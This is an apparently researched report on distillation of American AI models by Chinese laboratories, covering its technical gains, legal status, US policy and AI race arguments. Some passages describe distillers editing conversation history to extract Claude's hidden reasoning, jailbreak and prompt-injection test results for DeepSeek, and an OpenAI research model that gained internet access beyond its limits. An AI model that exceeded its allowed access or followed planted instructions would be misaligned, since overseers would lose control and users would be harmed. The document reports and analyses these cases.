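Two experiments from early 2025 suggest how much distillation can improve a model. Both used 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and tested them on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

| Student | Added training | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 27% |
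| The same model | 1,000 examples with reasoning from Google's Gemini | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B base model | Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 47% |
| The same model | 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 73% |

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran the Gemini experiment. A thousand examples can't contain much new mathematics, so the training probably taught Qwen to work for longer and check its steps, using mathematics it had already learned. DeepSeek ran the other experiment, with its own model, R1, as the teacher. This experiment is more useful because it compares distillation with the main alternative, reinforcement learning, in which the student model tries problems itself and software rewards the successful attempts. For this small model, distillation from R1 worked much better.

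R1 itself got its ability through reinforcement learning. This raised the score of an earlier version, R1-Zero, from about 16% to over 70% on the same examination, without any fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but going beyond existing models would probably require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Frontier laboratories would probably gain less than these small student models did, because they already train their own models to reason. Anthropic says it found significant gains in internal tests with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The most informative experiment would be to train two copies of a frontier-sized model, one with Claude's outputs and one without. Any of the accused laboratories could run this experiment, but none has published one.

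### How much of China's progress it explains

Independent developers tend to see distillation as a useful shortcut for part of the work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the major improvements come from reinforcement learning. Zyphra itself distils from other models. Lambert agrees that a teacher model can provide only limited help with reinforcement learning. Most of the computing at this stage goes into generating the student model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace, so a shortage of chips still constrains a laboratory that distils.

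A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the problems and grading the attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score answers against grading guides, and that Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers during a live training run, because it had spread its access over so many accounts. But the wider use of teachers as graders and problem-setters makes his limit less strict than it first appears.

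The quality of a laboratory's models seems to depend heavily on how it uses distilled data, not only on how much it collects. Between May and July, Anthropic observed more than six times as many exchanges from Alibaba as from Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in December. The comparison is rough, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects. Lambert points out that outputs from a strong teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem.

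The compute figures put a rough upper limit on how much distillation contributes. China's estimated compute shortage should put its models about ten months behind American ones, but the measured lag is three to six months. Unless the shortage is worse than estimated, distillation can account for at most the four-to-seven-month difference, and smuggled chips, rented chips and published research also account for part of it. Distillation seems most likely to contribute between a few weeks and three months, with larger gains in skills such as agentic coding, where American models were well ahead and the distilling laboratory had little data of its own. Lambert warns that the effect will be hard to measure as a time gap.

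That would make distillation important but not the core of Chinese AI. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, published by Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, also credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers and strong base models. It adds that learning from a good teacher model takes fewer resources than making the same discoveries independently.

### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

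Pure imitation aims at equality, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Filtering changes the target. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%

A developer who keeps only a teacher model's correct solutions can train the student on answers that are better than the teacher's average answer, and the student may then solve such problems more than 30% of the time. The student can also learn different skills from different teachers and improve further through reinforcement learning.

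Distilled models have sometimes outperformed versions of the models they learned from. The Shanghai group that copied o1 reported that a model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of distilled solutions beat o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on AIME math problems. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus.

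Surpassing one teacher model is much easier than overtaking the company that made it. A Chinese laboratory can't collect a model's answers until that model is available, and it then needs time to filter the answers and to train and release its own model. Meanwhile the American company is working on its next model, often using unreleased models as teachers. A laboratory that relied only on distillation would therefore stay behind. To take the lead, it would need to be better at something else, such as reinforcement learning or network design, and distillation could free some of its researchers and chips for that work.

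### Defences and what they have done so far

Anthropic's main technical defence is to make the outputs less useful for distillation. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, so a saved transcript contains less for a student model to learn from. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Software also checks for signs of bulk collection, and Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers. This could spoil their data, but honest customers flagged by mistake would also get worse answers.

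So far the defences have partly shifted distillation to other models. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's skill at cyberattacks and defence before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google and Meta models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Switching may be less of a setback for a laboratory than it seems. In 2025 the OpenThoughts project, which builds open training data for reasoning models, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher.

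The delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is the clearest sign that the defences can slow a laboratory. The company had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. A Reuters story in The Business Times cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. The same person said the new limits on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is a single anonymous source, and large models often run late for ordinary reasons. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 on 23 November, using an existing model of 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets this model match others three or four times its size. If so, Z.ai can still make progress while it waits for better training data.

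Chinese laboratories could also replace some of the lost data by paying people to write it. The Zyphra researcher thinks China has plenty of experts who could do this as well as Western data suppliers, and that laboratories prefer distillation because it is far cheaper and easier. If so, better defences would raise the cost of training a Chinese model and delay some releases, but laboratories with enough money could still teach their models many of the same skills.

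## Whether distillation is unlawful, and what Washington has done about it

American officials often call distillation theft, but courts have not ruled on whether it is illegal. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, told the New York Times in June 2026 that its legality was unclear, according to a note from her firm, Beck Reed Riden (*The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that legality depends on how the developer got access to the teacher model and what limits applied to that access.

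Suppose a laboratory in Beijing opens thousands of accounts with an American AI company under false names, pays the normal price, and trains its own model on the answers it gets from the company's model. The company could try to sue under contract, trade-secret, copyright or computer-misuse law, and prosecutors could try to bring fraud charges.

### Contract

The company's clearest claim is for breach of contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic has a similar ban (*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, 2025). Toner (2026), a researcher at Georgetown's CSET and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all found that the campaigns they detected breached their terms.

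But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The account holder may be a reseller in Singapore, and a laboratory that later buys saved transcripts has made no promise to the American company. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* adds the problem of preemption, in which federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are copyright claims in substance. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X's suit against the data company Bright Data partly for this reason. The American company can reply that it is enforcing a promise rather than claiming to own text, but appeals courts are divided on when that argument defeats preemption.

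A company that wins a judgment still has to collect it. Alibaba has offices and customers in the United States, so a judgment could cost it money. If a laboratory has no American assets, the company would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and China's Commerce Ministry already says the terms are unfair. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce in principle, because China belongs to the treaty that requires courts to honour most foreign awards. But the company would first have to prove that the laboratory used the false names and had agreed to arbitrate.

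### Trade secrets

A trade-secret claim can be brought against people who never accepted the terms. It would also allow for criminal charges and for sanctions under PAIPA, which covers only trade-secret theft. The company would have to show that the answers contained a secret and that the laboratory acquired it by improper means.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that a model's ordinary answers are not secret because anyone with an account can get them. The best reply, published in the national-security outlet War on the Rocks, is that the secret is the model's behaviour across millions of conversations, which a customer can extract only systematically and at scale. The reply also notes that companies restrict access through logins, fees, usage limits and terms of service.

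The false names help the company show improper means, since the federal definition includes misrepresentation. But the definition excludes reverse engineering, and Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* raises the comparison with buying a product and studying how it works. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal commentary, argues that this exception protects people who own a product outright, not customers who accept terms and then break them.

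The nearest precedent is Compulife v. Newman. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance prices and let the public look up individual quotes on a website. Competitors used a bot to take 43 million quotes in four days, according to Hecht's *Man vs. Machine* (2021). That is about 10.8 million a day, more than six times the rate at which Anthropic says Alibaba queried Claude. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that looking up quotes by hand would almost never be improper, but that using a bot to collect "an otherwise infeasible amount of data" might be. The court compared this to photographing a hidden secret from the air (Crowell & Moring, *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets*, 2020). The trial judge then found the competitors liable, and the appeals court agreed in 2024 (Proskauer, *Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret Misappropriation*, 2024).

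Compulife helps an AI company show that mass querying can be improper even when each answer is public. It is much less help in identifying the trade secret. The plaintiff in that case had a finished database, so the court could ask how much of it the competitors had taken. A model generates new answers on request, and nobody can say what share of Claude's ability 151 million exchanges contain. The ruling also does not bind federal judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

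Anthropic would have a stronger case over the reasoning it deliberately hides. Sokhansanj accepts that taking the full hidden reasoning would make a different case, but wrote in July that there was no evidence distillers had obtained it. Anthropic has since said that distillers edited earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning. If Anthropic can prove this, it can show that they obtained a secret no honest customer could buy. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes an early suit in which a medical AI company accused a Canadian competitor of using prompts to extract information from its AI system. Sokhansanj says a recent suit over jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's restrictions, settled before a judge reached the merits.

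American law can sometimes reach a Chinese defendant. In Motorola v. Hytera, an appeals court held in 2024 that the federal trade-secret law could cover a Chinese radio maker's worldwide sales because the company had marketed the products in the United States. Sending queries to American servers might give a court a similar reason to apply the law. But many Chinese AI laboratories have little American business to lose, so a judgment would put less pressure on them than on Hytera.

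### Copyright

Copyright is the weakest claim. American law protects only works with a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally does not make someone the author of the answer. It also rejected arguments that foreign distillation was a reason to change the law, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

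Even if a model's answers were copyrighted, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to enforce the copyright, because they assign customers any rights they have in the output. A Chinese court might even side with the distiller, because in 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in an image he had made by prompting an AI model.

The company's best argument concerns text its own staff wrote, such as the hidden instructions that guide a model's replies. A distiller who extracted and copied those instructions might infringe copyright, but such text accounts for very little of what a student model learns. The distiller can also cite old cases over Sega and Sony game consoles, in which courts allowed competitors to copy software to learn how it worked. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that distillation fits that pattern, since the student's developer studies what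 the original model does and never sees its code or parameters.

### Fraud and computer misuse

False identity matters most under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he misused it. Sokhansanj concludes that breaking a model's terms of service normally doesn't violate the Act either.

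The American company can argue that its service is closed to Chinese laboratories and that they use false names to get past that barrier. The laboratory can answer that the company issued the password itself, so the only restriction was a contract term about who may subscribe. The company's case is stronger if it bans an account and the same people return under another name. In 2016, a federal appeals court in California ruled against Power Ventures for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. Using someone else's login is even riskier. Sokhansanj cites United States v. Cuomo, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to extract protected records.

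Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to get money or property through lies sent electronically and carries up to 20 years in prison. Paying full price is no longer a complete defence for the laboratory, because the Supreme Court held in Kousisis v. United States (2025) that a lie used to obtain a deal can be fraud even if the victim loses no money. But prosecutors must still show that the laboratory was trying to obtain property. In 2023 the court rejected the theory that depriving someone of information needed for a business decision counts as taking property. A defence lawyer would argue that Anthropic lost only the chance to decide whom to serve.

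Neither charge requires proof of a trade secret, so both avoid the hardest question about distillation. Prosecutors would still have to arrest the defendants, and a manager in Beijing is safe from extradition. But the United States has extradition treaties with Singapore and Malaysia, so prosecutors have a better chance of arresting resellers there than staff at the laboratories those resellers supply.

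### The objection about copied books

American laboratories trained on the work of millions of people without asking them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI. The laboratories also distil from one another. Sokhansanj recounts that Elon Musk, testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI, acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said AI companies generally did this.

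Courts have so far been more lenient toward training than toward piracy. In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", but that Anthropic was not entitled to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Two days after the Bartz ruling, Vince Chhabria, the judge in Linwei Ding's case, ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, but he thought training without permission would often be unlawful if the model's output flooded the market for the originals.

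The American ruling closest to distillation is Thomson Reuters v. Ross, in which a judge held in 2025 that Ross could not train a legal research tool on case summaries from Thomson Reuters, mainly because the tool would compete with that company's own. A distilled model competes in the same way with the model whose answers it was trained on. But Thomson Reuters had a copyright in its summaries because human editors wrote them, while an AI company normally has no copyright in its model's answers.

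Anthropic's conduct towards authors would probably not excuse a distiller in court. A defendant can normally invoke a plaintiff's wrongdoing only if it concerns the same dealings, and the authors' complaint does not concern Moonshot. Defenders of the laboratories also argue that customers can easily replace Claude with Kimi but rarely use a chatbot in place of a particular novel. This argument is weaker under Judge Chhabria's reasoning that a model can hurt authors' sales without copying any one book.

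The objection is stronger against the word "theft". A company that defends learning from other people's books as fair use cannot easily call it stealing when others learn from its models' outputs. It can still consistently object to how someone got the material, which is roughly the distinction the judge drew in Bartz. On that view, a developer who uses false accounts is in the wrong, while one who buys answers openly has at most broken a contract. Sokhansanj reaches a similar position and warns that new rights over outputs would let the largest laboratories learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them.

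### What the government has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists its commitments: to share information with AI companies about distillation campaigns, help companies coordinate against them, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalty and creates no offence. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that any of this would frighten Chinese laboratories.

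The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced that month. As introduced, it would work like this:

1. Within 180 days, officials identify foreign organisations that have carried out "model extraction attacks" and foreign businesses that sell them access through fraudulent accounts.
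2. Within 210 days, they report to Congress. They also publish a list of attackers.
3. By the same deadline, the committee that manages the Entity List decides by majority vote whether to add organisations identified after the first assessment, along with affiliates at least half owned by them.
4. The president may freeze the American assets of those identified, but does not have to.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after an amendment moved the State Department's duties to Commerce, according to IAPS. Under the original text, officials could finish the first assessment on day 180 and would have to vote by day 210, so the required vote might cover only what they discovered in those 30 days.

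The bill would add little new power, since the government can already put foreign companies on the Entity List. The bill would mainly require officials to investigate, publish names and vote.

The bill's definition of an attack is broad. Extracting a closed model's capabilities to train another model counts if it involves false credentials, gets around access controls, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such training. A foreign person from any country who does this can be an "entity of concern". A Canadian university team that signed up honestly and repeated Stanford's Alpaca experiment could therefore qualify if the terms forbade it. Officials are unlikely to sanction such a team, but its lawyers might advise against the project. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill's aim and recommends changes to protect legitimate research.

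IAPS proposes going further by declaring in statute that any organisation identified under the bill has engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft, which would help make PAIPA sanctions available. The declaration would settle a point that companies might well lose in court. Sokhansanj worries that a definition written for Chinese laboratories would spread into ordinary lawsuits between American companies.

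| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Commits agencies to share information and explore penalties | In effect since April |
| H.R. 8283 | Investigation, public list, Entity List vote, optional sanctions | Approved in committee; not law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST defines distillation attacks and writes voluntary standards | Proposed in October |
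| Homeland Security order | Bans DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems | Issued in October |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bans all models from adversary countries on federal systems | Proposed |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced in October |
| Section 1651, Senate defence bill | Bars the Defense Department from Chinese models and their derivatives | Proposed |

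In June Huizenga filed an amendment to attach H.R. 8283 to a larger bill. Just Security had written that H.R. 8283 might become part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Washington had put no company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, and the October sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) concerned the files Linwei Ding copied from Google. On 20 November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP was still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

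### Sharing information without forming a cartel

Fraudulent account networks can move from one company to another, so each company would benefit from knowing what the others have seen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

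The worry is reasonable, because competitors who agree not to serve a customer may be organising an illegal boycott. Exchanging the internet addresses of fraudulent accounts is fairly safe, especially if each company decides for itself whether to block them. Agreeing on prices, contract terms or which start-ups to refuse would be much riskier. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges would probably survive in court, but cautious company lawyers will limit them anyway.

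Its author, whose organisation has asked for official guidance, wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue a statement like their 2014 one, which said antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress turned that position into a legal exemption in 2015 but had extended it only to 30 September 2026. An exemption for distillation would need tight limits, since the companies it helped would also gain the most from excluding new competitors.

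### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What officials or companies must show | Main costs | Effect on lawful users and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to see a security risk | Lost sales; customer screening | Extra checks by cloud companies and model platforms |
| Asset-freezing sanctions | An official finding | Possible Chinese retaliation; disrupted contracts | Legal doubt for Americans who use the company's open models |
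| Chip denial | Nothing about distillation | Lost chip sales; enforcement | Also hits laboratories that never distilled |
| Identity checks | Suspicion, or nothing if every customer must comply | Staff, software and lost revenue | Less privacy; some wrongful bans |
| Bans on using the models | The model's origin | Replacing software; dearer alternatives | Falls on users who copied nothing |

The Entity List apparently did not stop Z.ai, which Anthropic says was still collecting Claude's answers about a year and a half after its listing. The list restricts supplies, which a laboratory can often do without when all it needs is a login.

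Freezing assets would do more harm, particularly to a company with foreign investors and customers. It would also affect people outside China who have done nothing wrong. Just Security warns that a freeze would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and recommends licences and transition periods to limit the damage.

Chip denial works indirectly, by limiting what a laboratory can do with copied answers. It may also encourage copying, since CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as one way Chinese developers make up for their shortage of compute. Because chip denial requires no proof of copying, it does not reward laboratories that refrain from copying.

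Identity checks deal most directly with the false accounts, and they cost the government little because the companies do the work. They cannot catch everyone, since a real American company can resell its access. Zhou reports that Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its detection system and says its defences cut the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90% to 99%. If that error rate applies to accounts, a company with a million honest customers would wrongly flag up to a thousand of them. *DistillGuard* (2026) says that a single distillation query looks just like a legitimate one, and in its tests, rewording answers without changing their meaning did little to stop a student model from learning.

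Bans on using Chinese models are easy to justify for government systems that hold sensitive data, but they punish copying only by shrinking the market for the copied models. They are also hard to enforce for open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Its investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A wider ban would make such companies pay for replacements, although nobody accuses them of distilling Claude.

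To address the renaming problem, the Senate's defence bill would also ban models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including through distillation. Read broadly, the ban could exclude Nvidia's Llama Nemotron models, because Nvidia trained them partly on reasoning it had lawfully generated with DeepSeek R1.

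## Whether an American lead makes advanced AI safer

US officials hope that penalties for distillation, like the chip controls, will lengthen the American lead. Many supporters want the lead for military reasons. Some also think it would make AI itself less dangerous, because a developer that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Their opponents think the effort to stay ahead makes developers careless.

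### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a longer American lead would make advanced AI safer. He expected a dangerous period in which AI systems would rapidly improve their successors, leaving developers little time to check that the new systems did what people wanted. A country two months ahead would have to rush through this period, he argued, while one with a longer lead could use some of the extra time for safety work. Aschenbrenner profits from the build-out he called for. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that he went on to start a hedge fund, which now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

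Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) turns the argument into a conditional promise. If Anthropic had a model that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and release until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

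If the nearest rival is three to six months behind, the leader can pause development for at most that long before the rival builds a similar system. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks advocates of racing what they would do with a lead of a year or two. The leader could share its safety methods with the follower, which requires some trust, or use its advantage to stop the follower from building the system at all, which is roughly what Beijing fears.

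### The case that racing is the danger

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, attacked the idea of a race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West and that many of its promoters gain from it through investment or looser rules. He also says that the existing race to artificial general intelligence is mainly between American companies. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that race rhetoric could itself encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely.

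Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three ways an American push for the lead could end badly. The United States might lose the race it had provoked. Fear of falling behind might lead either country to automate nuclear decisions, or to attack its rival's data centres before the rival gained a decisive advantage. And if both countries weakened their safety rules to save time, people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and it would then make little difference which country had built them.

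A race also makes it harder to agree to stop. Each government would have to trust the other to keep its word, and a government that has announced its intention to dominate is hard to trust. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening of the White House's AI Action Plan, with its reference to a race for "global dominance", had made life difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules.

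There is good evidence that Americans cite the race to argue against regulation. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews.

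Critics of this position usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence. Others doubt that speed is so dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could stabilize relations between the powers. Rendall and his co-authors themselves accept that advanced AI might help monitor arms-control agreements and reduce miscalculation.

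Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the Chinese government's intentions was the stronger one when he wrote. China's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention artificial general intelligence, and Beijing has not pooled the country's chips in one national project. His word "fiction" is harder to defend at the end of 2026, now that China restricts foreign travel by its leading AI staff, but the change fits his warning that the story could become self-fulfilling.

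### A model both sides can cite

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI.

- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *c* − *s* is the team's score, and the highest score wins.
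- *e* is hostility, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is low, cutting corners improves a team's chances of winning more than skill does.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected value of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will not try to overtake as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which works out as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

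*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Take a gap of 0.3 and a hostility of 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Chip controls could change either number:

| Situation | Gap | Hostility | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls widen the gap | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Controls widen the gap and raise hostility | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |
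| An agreement lowers hostility | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |

Supporters of the controls can cite the second row, and opponents can cite the third. In this model, a policy makes AI safer only if it widens the gap proportionally more than it increases hostility.

The gap that matters is between the first and second teams, which are usually both American. Chip controls hold back Moonshot but don't widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters could answer that two companies in the same country have less to fear from each other. Armstrong and his co-authors assume equal hostility between all teams but note that it could vary. If an American rival is 0.1 behind with a hostility of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. A Chinese rival 0.3 behind with a hostility of 1 would reduce that to 0.3, so holding back the Chinese team would help.

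Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, a *μ* of 1 and maximum hostility, the risk averages 67% if both teams know each other's capability and their own, and 50% if neither knows even its own. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is has less reason to cut safety to exactly the level needed to win. With five teams and full information, the risk rises to 83%.

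The model leaves out the main argument for a lead, that extra months of research can make a system safer. Its teams choose a safety level once, and more safety always lowers their score. It treats the teams' capabilities as independent, but Chinese laboratories learn from American papers and outputs, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its followers. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a weaker AI model that anyone can download may help criminals. It also assumes that the teams cannot negotiate or inspect one another, and that they know exactly how much risk they are taking. The model is useful for showing how the gap between teams and the hostility between them have opposing effects, but its percentages are not forecasts.

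### Whether leaders have slowed down

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Under the new rules, monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they must pause the run.

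The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in November that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

Together, the two pauses took about 25 days, or 14% to 27% of a lead of three to six months. OpenAI paused because of incidents and gaps in its own controls, so the pauses are poor evidence that it slowed down because it was ahead of China. But it paused while Anthropic was a close competitor, which the simplest version of the racing argument would not predict.

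Anthropic, by contrast, dropped a unilateral safety commitment in February 2026. Its first policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached a dangerous level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for persuading others to act. It also said that federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and that the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

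The policy itself adds a reason closer to the racing model: if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

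This is fairly strong evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because it comes from a company with a commercial interest in looking careful. Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but that promise would apply only if OpenAI fell well behind, so a longer lead over China would not trigger it.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of using a lead. The selected organisations could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. They had roughly four to seven months to do this, based on AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills. Using a lead this way requires the developer to delay general release but not to pause training.

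### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic and other American developers argue that an American lead is also safer because Chinese copies of their models lack the original protections. This is plausible. Models learn during training to refuse some requests, but a distiller who keeps only useful answers discards those refusals. Classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, stay on the American company's servers. However, distillers can't copy answers that the classifiers block, as Z.ai found with Claude Fable's cyber skills.

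The published tests show that some Chinese models had weak safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from a user's task.

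Tests of DeepSeek's R1 don't show that copying other models weakened its safeguards. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco, an American network-equipment company, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. R1 blocked none of them, but Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, blocked 4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 14%. OpenAI's o1-preview blocked 74%. The simplest explanation is that some developers put more work into safeguards than others. A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained on another model's answers and one trained without them.

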